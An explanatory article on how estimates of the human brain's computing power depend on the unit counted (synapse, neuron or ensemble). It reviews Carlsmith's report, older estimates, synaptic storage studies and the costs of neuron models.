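# Synapses, neurons or ensembles: the unit of computation in estimates of the brain's computing power

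## How brain compute is estimated, and what counts as a unit

An estimate of the brain's computing power is a figure for how fast a computer would have to work to do what a human brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used such figures to forecast when hardware would catch up with people, and some forecasts of AI progress still start from one. The figures vary widely. John von Neumann, counting neurons in 1958, came to 1e11 bits per second (1e11 is a 1 followed by eleven zeros). Paul Thagard, counting proteins in 2002, came to 1e21 calculations per second. Carlsmith (2020) lists both in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than thirty experts. Ignorance about the brain explains some of the gap, but the main difference between these two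 estimates is what each man counted.

Most estimates multiply the number of components of one type in the brain by how often each is active and by the number of operations assigned to each activation. The type of component chosen is the unit of computation. The usual candidates are the synapse, the single neuron and the ensemble, a group of tens to thousands of neurons whose joint activity supposedly carries one signal.

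### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its branching dendrites collect input from other neurons. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre called the axon. The axon splits into branches, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a very thin gap. An arriving spike can release chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. The expected size of this voltage change is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not any neurotransmitter is released.

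A computer's power is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. A floating point number is a string of digits multiplied by a power of some base, as in scientific notation, and one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of them. Carlsmith gives about 1e14 FLOP/s for a V100, a graphics chip that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, and about 4e17 FLOP/s for the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion. To apply this measure to the brain, one can ask how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's tasks, without assuming that the brain itself does arithmetic.

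### The counting formula and a reference brain

Written out, the recipe is

*operations per second = number of units × events per unit per second × operations per event*

Worked examples can use a simplified reference brain with 1e11 neurons, 1e14 synapses, and one spike per neuron per second. The neuron count is rounded up from that of Azevedo and colleagues (2009), cited by Carlsmith, who found 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons in the average adult male brain. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in all, and the reference brain uses the low end. One spike per second is the top of Carlsmith's preferred range of 0.1 to 1, though several older estimates used 10 or even 100.

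The reference brain performs 1e11 operations per second if the unit is the neuron and each spike counts as one operation, or 1e14 if the unit is the synapse and each synaptic event counts as one. Grouping the neurons into ensembles of 100 gives 1e9 units, but estimating their operations per second also requires an assumed rate of activity.

The thousandfold gap between the first two totals may reflect how many operations are counted for each event rather than a disagreement about the brain. Each spike in the reference brain reaches 1,000 synapses. If handling a spike properly means adding 1,000 weights to the voltages of the receiving cells, then one neuron event takes 1,000 operations, and the count by neurons also gives 1e14. Changing the unit changes the total only when the operations counted for each event don't make up the difference, which means someone is claiming that the detail below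 the chosen unit can safely be left out. That claim is the substance of any choice of unit, and the formula has no term for it.

The middle factor also depends on what counts as an "event". An event may be a spike, or it may be a time step in a simulation that updates every neuron whether or not anything has happened to it. With one-millisecond steps, the reference brain has 1e14 neuron updates per second, compared with 1e11 spikes per second.

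### Operations, storage and transmission

Discussions of the brain's "information-processing capacity" conflate three quantities: operations performed per second, bits stored, and bits transmitted per second. These have different units, and no fixed factor converts one into another.

Two of the older estimates in Carlsmith's survey mix bits with operations, and they convert between them at different rates. In 1996, Robert Freitas took 1e10 neurons with 1e3 synapses each, active ten times a second, and got 1e14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's word, to reach about 1e12 FLOP/s. In 1998, Nick Bostrom took 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, active a hundred times a second, multiplied by 5 bits per signal, and called the result 1e17 operations per second. Freitas therefore counted a bit as 1/64 of an operation, while Bostrom counted it as a whole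 one. Neither calculation gives a reason why moving a bit should require any particular amount of arithmetic.

A system can take in and send out few bits and still do a lot of computation in between. RSA-240, a number used as a factoring challenge, takes about 800 bits to write down, but factoring it took some 900 years of processor time on a 2.1 GHz core. This matters for estimates of brain compute because the brain's inputs and outputs look modest. If a neuron receives one spike per second at each of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and each spike is timed to within a millisecond, then each spike carries about 10 bits and the neuron takes in 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. The neuroscientist Markus Meister put the output of a whole person, measured in various motor tasks, at only 10 to 40 bits per second. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted took narrow channels as a sign that neurons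 do something fairly simple. Carlsmith thought the argument might well be a good one, but could not find a way to get from bits to FLOP/s.

Storage is estimated separately from computation. Bartol and colleagues (2015), cited by Carlsmith, estimate that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information. At 4.7 bits each, 1e14 synapses would hold about 60 terabytes, regardless of how active they are. Extra computation can sometimes substitute for memory. Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic weights by having the computer regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step, which required more operations.

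van Son (2018), in *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations*, proposes a measure that combines the two, the bits a device holds summed over the steps for which it holds them. By that yardstick the memory of a 2007 desktop computer contributes more than twice as much as its processor, which is the reverse of the ranking that an operation count would give. FLOP/s estimates deal with the problem by assumption. Carlsmith supposes that memory and bandwidth are available in whatever amounts the arithmetic needs, which means that his totals are not specifications for a machine anybody could order.

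### Four senses of "unit"

"Unit of computation" can mean four things, and arguments about the brain often slide from one to another.

- **Causal part:** the smallest part whose state makes a difference to behaviour.
- **Reliable carrier:** the smallest part that carries a signal reliably.
- **Sufficient description:** the coarsest description from which one can still reproduce the behaviour.
- **Unit of account:** whatever is convenient to count, with no claim that the brain computes in such pieces.

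An example from electronics shows how they can differ. Suppose an engineer has to build logic gates from unreliable transistors, each of which gives the wrong output on one clock tick in ten, independently of the others. Each gate would need only one reliable transistor, but the engineer uses five unreliable ones, feeds them the same input and takes a majority vote. If the voting circuit never errs, the gate is wrong on fewer than one tick in a hundred. She then wires 100 such gates into an adder, which adds two numbers on every tick, a million times a second.

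In this device, a group of five transistors carries a signal reliably, although no single transistor does. A single transistor can still determine the output, because on about one tick in twenty the other four split two against two and the fifth decides the result. Someone who only wants to replace the device can describe it as an adder and ignore the gates. The device performs 5e8 transistor events, 1e8 gate operations or 1e6 additions per second. All three figures are correct, but a rival manufacturer who wants to know how much arithmetic would match the product should use the number of additions.

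The gaps are bigger for real chips. A V100 has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Carlsmith points out that someone who did not understand the chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its performance at 2e19 FLOP/s. It actually performs 1e14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. He also cites hobbyists who simulated the 6502, a simple microprocessor that originally ran at about 1 MHz, transistor by transistor. On a computer running at about 1 GHz, their simulation reached 1 kHz, or a million ticks of the host for each tick of the simulated chip. The size of the corresponding error for brains is unknown, because nobody knows which brain part, if any, plays the transistor's role. But the examples show that careful counting at the wrong level can produce an error larger than the uncertainties about synapse numbers and firing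 rates combined.

*Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) shows most clearly how an estimate depends on the unit chosen, because it uses three. Counting synapse operations, at 1e15 synapses and 10 impulses per second, gives 1e16 per second. Counting the "analog adds" needed to reproduce the eye's processing, and scaling up to the whole brain, gives 1e12 to 1e14 per second. The third unit is the distance nerve impulses travel. From the energy an impulse uses to travel one millimetre, Merkle calculated that all the brain's impulses together can cover at most 2e15 millimetres per second. To convert this distance into synapse operations, he reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which allows at most 100 synaptic delays of a millisecond each, while the signal travels about 100 millimetres, so there is about one synapse per millimetre.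 Merkle remarks that an analog add seems a more powerful operation than a synapse operation, which would explain why the brain performs fewer of them. His conclusion nevertheless combines the estimates into a single range of 1e13 to 1e16 "operations" per second, without making clear which kind of operation is meant.

Distinguishing the senses of "unit" matters most for arguments from noise. Evidence that a single synapse often fails shows that it carries signals unreliably, but an unreliable synapse can still make a difference, as the bad transistor does in the adder. Nor does this evidence alone show that a model of averaged groups would reproduce what the brain does. The engineer knows that only the majority matters in the adder because she designed it that way. Neuroscientists have no such design to consult, and for most circuits outside the early sensory and motor systems, they do not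 know what task the circuit performs.

### Four methods, and how far three of them avoid the unit

Carlsmith groups the ways of estimating brain compute into four methods. His mechanistic method, the general form of the counting approach, estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He decides which details matter by looking at signals between cells. What happens inside a cell affects performance only if it changes what that cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets the outgoing signals right can leave out the rest. He then adds up the compute for ordinary signalling by spikes and synapses, for learning, and for everything else (slow chemical messengers, glial cells, electrical synapses and so on), which he guesses adds little. The method requires a unit, and he uses two, assigning compute to synapses per synaptic event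 and to neurons per time step. The result is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The functional method starts with a brain region whose job a computer can already do, estimates the computing power the computer needs for it, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information, and takes the ratio of their computing power to be similar. These methods are attractive because they don't require deciding first what the brain computes with.

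Moravec's estimate from the retina, the sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye, is the best-known case. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion. He knew from his work on robot vision that one such detection takes a computer about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying signals from its own patch of the visual field, and he allowed ten detections per patch per second because people cannot tell separate images apart much faster than that. Multiplying a million by 10 by 100 gives 1e9 calculations per second for the retina. He estimated that the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded that to 100,000, and arrived at 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

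No synapse, neuron model or firing rate appears anywhere in that sum. But the question of the unit comes back at the last step, because the multiplier depends on what one takes the brain to have more of. Carlsmith works out the alternatives, all starting from Moravec's 1e9:

| Basis for scaling up | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Whole brain, calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
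| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 |

Moravec and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, disagreed about which unit to use, although neither was modelling one. Moravec defended comparing the retina with the rest of the brain by mass and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting cells would understate the rest of the brain. Sandberg replied that the two tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

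Moravec's starting figure for the retina is also open to doubt. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to come, adapts to changes in light and dampens vision during rapid eye movements. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output spikes need far more compute than Moravec allowed, roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, which scales up to between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats these estimates as weak evidence because the networks may be much larger than the task requires. He also suspects that part of the gap arises because the networks have to reproduce the retina's spikes, which is a more detailed task than the edge and motion detection Moravec counted.

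The other two methods only partly avoid choosing a unit. AI Impacts, a research group, measured the brain's communication in "traversed edges per second", a benchmark for how fast a computer can search through a random network. To apply it to a brain, they treated each synaptic event as one edge crossed, so the synapse is still the unit. The limit method depends less on the choice of unit, since a cap on energy holds for the brain as a whole. But it caps bit erasures, at about 7e21 per second, and converting those to FLOP/s requires assuming that a useful operation in the brain erases at least about one bit and that about one FLOP would replace it. Functional estimates from the visual cortex depend on what share of the cortex an image classifier replaces, and Carlsmith doubts that this question has an answer.

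### Enough, as against the minimum or the equivalent

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study, uses an analogy to explain what such numbers are for. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one bridge that crosses it. If the existing bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but not necessarily the minimum, because the builders may have used more than they needed. If it is steel, one can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, which also gives a sufficient number. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no definite answer unless "equivalent" is defined more precisely.

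A brain estimate of this kind is therefore an estimate of how much compute would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. The minimum could be lower than any figure derived from studying brains, since evolution had to work with slow, unreliable cells and could never start again from scratch. The brain's equivalent in compute is harder to define. One might define it as the compute needed to do the tasks the way the brain does them, but that requires deciding how closely the computer has to resemble the brain, whether down to ensembles, neurons, synapses or molecules. Each choice gives a different number, so a single figure would require first establishing that one unit is the right one to count.

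When an estimate aims for enough compute to match the brain's performance, choosing too coarse a unit is a more serious error than choosing too fine a one. If a model that tracked every synapse would reproduce that performance, a count by synapses gives a sufficient budget, though it may be too high if most of the detail is superfluous. A count by ensembles gives a lower number, which is insufficient if anything that matters happens below the level of the ensemble. Carlsmith notes that a fine-grained count can also fall short where nobody has checked that a model at that level would work. Still, a coarser unit needs more evidence to support it, because it assumes that more of the brain's detail can be left out.

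## The synapse as the unit

Most published estimates of the brain's computing power count synaptic events. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, so they are a natural place to look for most of the computation. Carlsmith starts from 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a low rate that he accepts mainly because spikes use so much energy. Multiplying the two gives 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, so modelling them would take 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The reference brain, with 1e14 events per second, would take 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

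That range spans four orders of magnitude. The synapse count contributes one, the firing rate contributes another, and the computation required for each synaptic event contributes two. Better measurements could narrow the count and the rate, but the computation per event is harder to estimate because it depends on how much synaptic detail a model can leave out.

### Earlier counts and their inputs

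Merkle and Bostrom used the same method with different inputs, as did Kurzweil in 1999, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar in 2010 and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017. Carlsmith quotes each author's inputs. The last column below shows each author's operations per event multiplied by the reference brain's 1e14 events per second.

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Product, per second | Reference brain, per second |
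|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5e14 | 100 | 5 (bits) | 2.5e17 | 5e14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 | 1e14 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4e14 | 5 | about 50 | 6e16 | 5e15 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 1e15 | 1 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e14 |

Merkle, Kurzweil and Tegmark all allow one operation per event, and with the same brain they all get 1e14, although their own totals differ by a factor of 20. Bostrom's product is 250 times Tegmark's. The firing rate accounts for a factor of 100 and the 5 bits for a factor of 5, and his smaller synapse count takes back a factor of 2. So most of the spread among the simple counts comes from how many synapses each author assumed and how often they were active. (Freitas, who divided his bits by 64, is an exception.)

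Sarpeshkar's total is high mainly because he assigns more operations to each event. It is within a factor of six of Merkle's only by coincidence, since Merkle assumed about eight times as many events and Sarpeshkar assigned about fifty times as many operations to each.

These calculations were rough. Bostrom wrote 1e17 where his inputs give 2.5e17. Mead (1990), also cited by Carlsmith, assumed 1e16 synapses and ten pulses per second, which gives 1e17 operations per second, but reported 1e16. Similar totals from these estimates are not independent evidence, because the estimates share a method. As Carlsmith points out, if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

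This method is still in use. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much machine cognition a civilisation's energy supply could support, and takes 1e16 FLOP/s as the central value for one brain. He cites reviews that count synaptic events as floating point operations. But if neurons average no more than one spike per second and there are at most 1e15 synapses, one FLOP per event gives at most 1e15 FLOP/s, so a total of 1e16 needs at least ten FLOPs per event.

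### What one FLOP per event assumes

The simplest version of the count, with one FLOP per event, relies on four premises:

- Each synaptic event changes the receiving cell's voltage by a certain amount, the synapse's weight.
- That change matters to the task.
- One addition captures it.
- A synapse that receives no spike needs no computation.

Counting events that don't affect the task only makes the budget larger than necessary. The last two premises matter most, because the budget may be too small if an event needs more than one addition or if silent synapses also need computation.

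The weight a model gives a synapse is only an average, because a real synapse doesn't add the same amount each time a spike arrives. It releases transmitter with a probability that ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. Most neural network models leave this randomness out. A model could include it by drawing a random number for each spike, which Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's study, expected to take little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

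The average also shifts during a burst of spikes. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) says that synapses with a low release probability grow markedly stronger during a burst and then slowly weaken, while those with a high probability weaken quickly. A model that tracks these changes needs one or two extra variables per synapse and a few more operations per event, which is more than the one-FLOP rule allows but well within the budget of 100.

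Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head involves a vast number of synaptic events, but a computer can do it in a single operation. This is an extreme case, since evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication, and recognising a predator would be a fairer test. Still, the number of synaptic events in a task can be a very poor guide to the arithmetic it needs. Carlsmith finds it plausible that a model could work without simulating individual synapses, using less than 1e13 FLOP/s.

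One addition is enough to represent a synaptic event. A spike either arrives or it doesn't, so multiplying it by the synapse's weight would only ever give the weight itself or zero. Some estimates treat the event as a multiplication because artificial neural networks multiply each input by a weight before adding it. In those networks, the input is closer to a firing rate than to a single spike. Each connection takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, but a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, which suggests fewer than two operations per spike.

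A more serious objection is that the effect of a spike lasts. Transmitter opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane, current flows, and the channels close again over some milliseconds. Adam Marblestone, another of the experts Carlsmith consulted, said that a model without this time course would give the wrong output, because it matters whether incoming spikes coincide and add up properly. The time course accounts for most of Sarpeshkar's estimate. He allowed at least one FLOP for multiplying by the weight and 40 for a response lasting 20 milliseconds. His total of 6e16 implies about 50 FLOPs per event, which leaves roughly ten for learning and for the cell's decision whether to fire. Carlsmith was not sure what Sarpeshkar had in mind with the 40, but two operations for each millisecond of the response would give that number.

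If that is the reasoning, much of the computation may be avoidable. When all the synapses on a cell have the same time course and their effects add up, the computer can keep a running total for the whole cell, adding each new weight and letting the total decay, instead of tracking every synapse's response separately. For a response that rises and then falls, this takes two additions per event and about four operations per cell per millisecond. In the reference brain, that comes to 2e14 plus 4e14, or 6e14 FLOP/s, whereas counting 40 FLOPs for every event would give 4e15 FLOP/s. Cells have several kinds of synapse, so a realistic model would need several running totals, but still far fewer than a thousand. Marblestone and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador both thought it likely that a model could summarise the time course fairly easily or leave it out.

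The shortcut fails if a synapse's effect depends on what its neighbours are doing. Kurzweil's later estimate, from 2005, allows 1,000 calculations per event to cover such interactions in the dendrites, for a total of 1e19 calculations per second. Carlsmith chose his upper figure of 100, rather than measuring it, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for anything else he might have missed. He considers learning an especially likely reason why a fairly brain-like model would need more than 1e15 FLOP/s.

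**Silent synapses need no computation.** This premise affects the total more than any other single premise. Without it, a simulation could update every synapse on every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, and the total in FLOP/s is that number times the FLOPs per update. In the reference brain, only one update in a thousand would involve a spike.

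Researchers differ on whether to update synapses at every time step or only when a spike arrives. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), cited by Carlsmith, updated each neuron at every time step but each synapse only when a spike arrived. In their study of whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) counted operations at every time step and estimated 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith suspects an error in that figure, since 1e15 items at 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 steps per second would require 1e19 FLOP/s.

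Physical processes continue at a synapse even when it is silent. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* analyses how the number of receptors at a synapse fluctuates, which tends to erase the stored strength, and how the cell uses energy to preserve it. A computer can hold a number in memory without doing any arithmetic on it, so this part of the brain's energy use has no counterpart in FLOPs. A computer also doesn't need to keep updating a quantity that only decays at a known rate, because the program can record the time of the last spike and calculate the decay when the next one arrives.

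Learning is harder to handle this way. The strength of a synapse changes with the timing of arriving spikes relative to the receiving cell's own, so each time a cell fires, the program may have to revisit all the synapses on it. In the reference brain this adds 1e11 × 1,000, or 1e14, updates per second, which doubles the total. Only a learning rule that responds continuously to something like the receiving cell's voltage would require updates every millisecond, which would multiply the number by a thousand. The premise therefore looks fairly safe for transmission and for many kinds of learning, though nobody knows the brain's learning rules well enough to settle the matter.

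Computer hardware is another obstacle, because ordinary chips for neural networks don't skip multiplications by zero. The chip maker Cerebras, quoted by Carlsmith, says this wastes 50 to 98% of multiplications. At one FLOP per event, one V100 matches the reference brain on paper. Processing every synapse every millisecond, at one FLOP each, would take a thousand V100s. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, not a fact about what the brain's tasks require. That is reasonable when estimating how much arithmetic would be enough in principle, but it doesn't help someone who has to run the model on chips that cannot skip the zeros.

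### How many strengths can a synapse have?

To add a synapse's weight, a computer has to store it, and the precision required depends on how many different strengths a synapse can have. Bartol and colleagues found a way to estimate this number from anatomy. Many synapses sit on a spine, a small bulb on the dendrite, and the volume of the spine's head is a good guide to the synapse's strength. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, so both have received the same spikes and been exposed to the same activity in the receiving cell. If that history determines a synapse's strength, the two should end up the same size, and any difference shows how imprecisely the strength is set.

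The team looked for such pairs in the hippocampus of adult rats, a brain region involved in forming memories. They reconstructed a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres from electron microscope images of thin slices, and measured the 287 spines completely inside it. The main comparison used ten pairs from this block and seven from two other animals. For each pair, the team calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the two head volumes divided by their mean. The median CV was 0.083, and small synapses matched as closely as large ones. When one axon had formed synapses on two different dendrites, the CV was 0.39 and the sizes matched no better than those of spines paired at random.

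To get from this to a number of strengths, Bartol and colleagues treated each strength as a bell curve of sizes with a CV of 0.083. They then spaced the curves so that an ideal observer, given one spine head, would assign it to the correct curve 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. Each strength is then about 17% larger than the one below it. The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest, so the number of distinguishable sizes is

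*N = log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26*

and since 26 is about 2 to the power of 4.7, a synapse can store about 4.7 bits. The choice of threshold matters little. Requiring the observer to be right 76% of the time gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

The result is more sensitive to the range of sizes. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, point out that adding a single very large spine from an older data set would raise the 26 sizes to 39. Their own method sorts all the spine heads by size and groups them into bins. Each bin starts with the smallest head not yet binned and includes every larger head whose CV with it is below the median for the matched pairs. This gives 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4, and the very large spine adds only one more. If synapses used all 24 sizes equally, each would store 4.59 bits. The actual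 distribution is not quite even and gives 4.1 bits.

Samavat and colleagues reused the block of tissue and the ten pairs from 2015, so their result is a check on the method, not an independent replication. Their median CV of 0.12 looks less precise than 0.083, but the formula may explain the difference. They calculate the standard deviation by dividing by *N* − 1, which for a pair gives a value √2 times as large as dividing by *N*, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117.

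Both studies infer strength from size and rely on a few pairs from one part of the rat brain. The number of strengths probably isn't fixed. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that capacity in another part of the rat hippocampus grew after the kind of stimulation that strengthens synapses.

Other evidence suggests far fewer levels. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, a summary of the 2015 result, reports that synapses in the hippocampus were previously believed to store one to two bits each. Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), cited by Carlsmith, concluded from experiments that the number of distinguishable strengths can be as small as two, which is one bit. Sandberg and Bostrom cited evidence for figures as low as 0.25 bits. However, Enoki and colleagues (2009) found that individual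 synapses in the hippocampus change strength in graded steps rather than simply switching on and off.

Some of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. A microscope can measure a spine directly, but the receiving neuron has only the transmitter that reaches it, and many spikes release none. If the release probability is *p*, the number of spikes it takes to average the noise down to a given CV is

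*n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)*

To reach a CV of 0.083, a synapse with a release probability of 0.1 would need to average over 1,306 spikes, which takes about 22 minutes at one spike per second. With a release probability of 0.5, it would need 145 spikes, or a little under two and a half minutes. Bartol and colleagues use this calculation to argue that a synapse must average its activity over minutes to regulate its size so precisely. They accept that the stored value cannot be read back out from a single spike. A synapse could therefore have 26 distinguishable sizes even though a single synaptic event conveys far less than 4.7 bits about its size.

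*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes the upper bound set by the number of possible synaptic states, which an ideal observer could reach by inspecting the synapses directly, from the amount a network can store and safely retrieve through its firing. Coarse synapses may do quite well on the second measure. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that below a critical number of synapses per neuron, comparable to biological numbers, synapses with a few discrete levels store about as much as synapses with continuously adjustable weights. So even good evidence that synapses have only two levels would not show that a model can ignore them.

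### Why stored bits are not operations

In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin distinguish a memory system's activity state, which is the pattern of firing, from its storage state, which is the pattern of connections and their strengths. The 4.7 bits belong to the storage state and don't depend on how many events the synapse takes part in. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) describes the theory of information in firing as well established, but says there is no framework for information in the connections and aims to supply one.

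In a synapse-based estimate, the number of bits per synapse determines how many bits the computer needs for each number it adds. Five bits are enough to represent 26 synaptic strengths. Koch (1999), cited by Carlsmith, put the useful resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. If synapses had two strengths instead of 26, each number would need fewer bits, but the number of additions would stay the same. Bostrom's total, by contrast, would fall to a fifth if each signal carried one bit instead of five.

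Operations on numbers with fewer bits use less energy. Sharma lists peak figures for Nvidia's B200 chip of about 4e12 operations per joule at 16 bits and about 4e13 at 4 bits. The precision of synapses can therefore change the energy a simulation uses by a factor of ten without changing the number of operations.

Two sources misreport these bit figures. The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), a press release on the follow-up study, says each of the 24 strength categories holds between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. In the study, that is the information gained by knowing which of the 24 categories a synapse belongs to. Sharma cites the 2015 study for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but the study found 26 states, or 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states would store only about 2.2 bits, and 1e14 such synapses would hold about 28 terabytes instead of 60. The mistake doesn't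 affect his figure of 1e16 FLOP/s, because that calculation doesn't use the number of states per synapse.

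## The single neuron as the unit

Counting neurons instead of synapses sometimes gives a smaller total, as in von Neumann's estimate of 1e11 bits per second, because the brain has far fewer neurons. But the total also depends on how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce a neuron's input-output function, which converts the spikes arriving at a thousand or more synapses into the neuron's own spikes. Depending on the model, this takes from one operation every ten milliseconds to about twenty million every millisecond. For 1e11 neurons, that is 1e13 to 2e21 FLOP/s, a much wider range than synapse counts give.

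### Neuron models and their costs

The models that need the least computation are point neurons, which add up all their inputs in one place and ignore the shape of the dendrites. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first in 1943. It sums its weighted inputs and compares the result with a threshold. Fitch (2023) complains in *Cellular computation and cognition* that the units in artificial neural networks have changed little since. A common modern version, the ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which takes about one FLOP once the sum is available.

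An integrate-and-fire model also tracks how a neuron's voltage changes over time. The voltage leaks away between inputs, and when it reaches a threshold the model fires and resets. This takes roughly 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Izhikevich objected that such a model cannot reproduce some of the most basic behaviours of cortical neurons, such as firing more slowly as a steady input continues. His own model has two equations, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond and, he says, can reproduce these behaviours. The 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the currents through the different ion channels in the membrane and requires about 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond. Compartmental models add further detail by dividing the dendrites into segments, each with its own voltage.

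Carlsmith scales these models up to the whole brain:

| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2e17 |
| Deep network imitating a cortical cell | 2e7 | 2e21 |
| Detailed compartmental model of the same cell | 1e10 (a loose guess) | 1e24 |

The first three rows cover only the decision whether to fire. They leave out the summing of synaptic inputs, which Carlsmith estimates separately, from synaptic events, at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The last two rows start from the raw input spikes, so they replace both the firing and the synaptic estimates.

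The length of the time step can matter as much as the choice of model. The Hodgkin-Huxley row assumes that the computer updates every neuron every tenth of a millisecond. Sarpeshkar also allowed 1,200 FLOPs for a firing decision, but only once per spike. That gives 1.2e14 FLOP/s for the reference brain, a thousandth of the figure in the table. Christiano thought a program could let inputs accumulate for a while and then calculate the spikes the neuron would have produced in that time.

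Other evidence suggests a higher figure. Hansel and colleagues (1998), cited by Carlsmith, found that networks of integrate-and-fire neurons can need very small time steps to synchronise correctly, about 0.001 milliseconds in some conditions. At 5 to 13 FLOPs per step, the whole brain would then need 5e17 to 1.3e18 FLOP/s, more than with the far more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses steps of one millisecond, and his simulated networks can recognise written numbers. Carlsmith settles on 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, treats the Izhikevich model's 1e15 as a decent default, and suspects that running a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron would be overkill.

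### How accurate does a model have to be?

Simple models can predict a neuron's spikes quite well under some conditions. In one of the many results Carlsmith collected, Brette and Gerstner (2005) predicted 96% of the spikes of a detailed simulated neuron to within two milliseconds. A review by Naud and Gerstner (2012) reports that simple models predict 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in living pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. Some spikes are unpredictable because a cell doesn't respond identically each time to the same input.

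Most of these experiments inject current straight into the cell body, so they bypass whatever the dendrites do. Naud and colleagues (2014) injected noisy current into the long upper dendrite as well as the cell body. Their two-compartment model predicted half the spikes, or 72% after allowing for inconsistency in the cell's own responses. A fairer test would deliver a known pattern of spikes to thousands of synapses in a living animal and record what comes out, but De Schutter told Carlsmith that nobody could reliably do this.

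It is also unclear how accurate a model of a neuron needs to be. Where the neuron's task is unknown, nobody can check whether the model's errors would interfere with that task. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation from statistics about common sounds and turn-taking, which could get many features right without ever producing a meaningful sentence.

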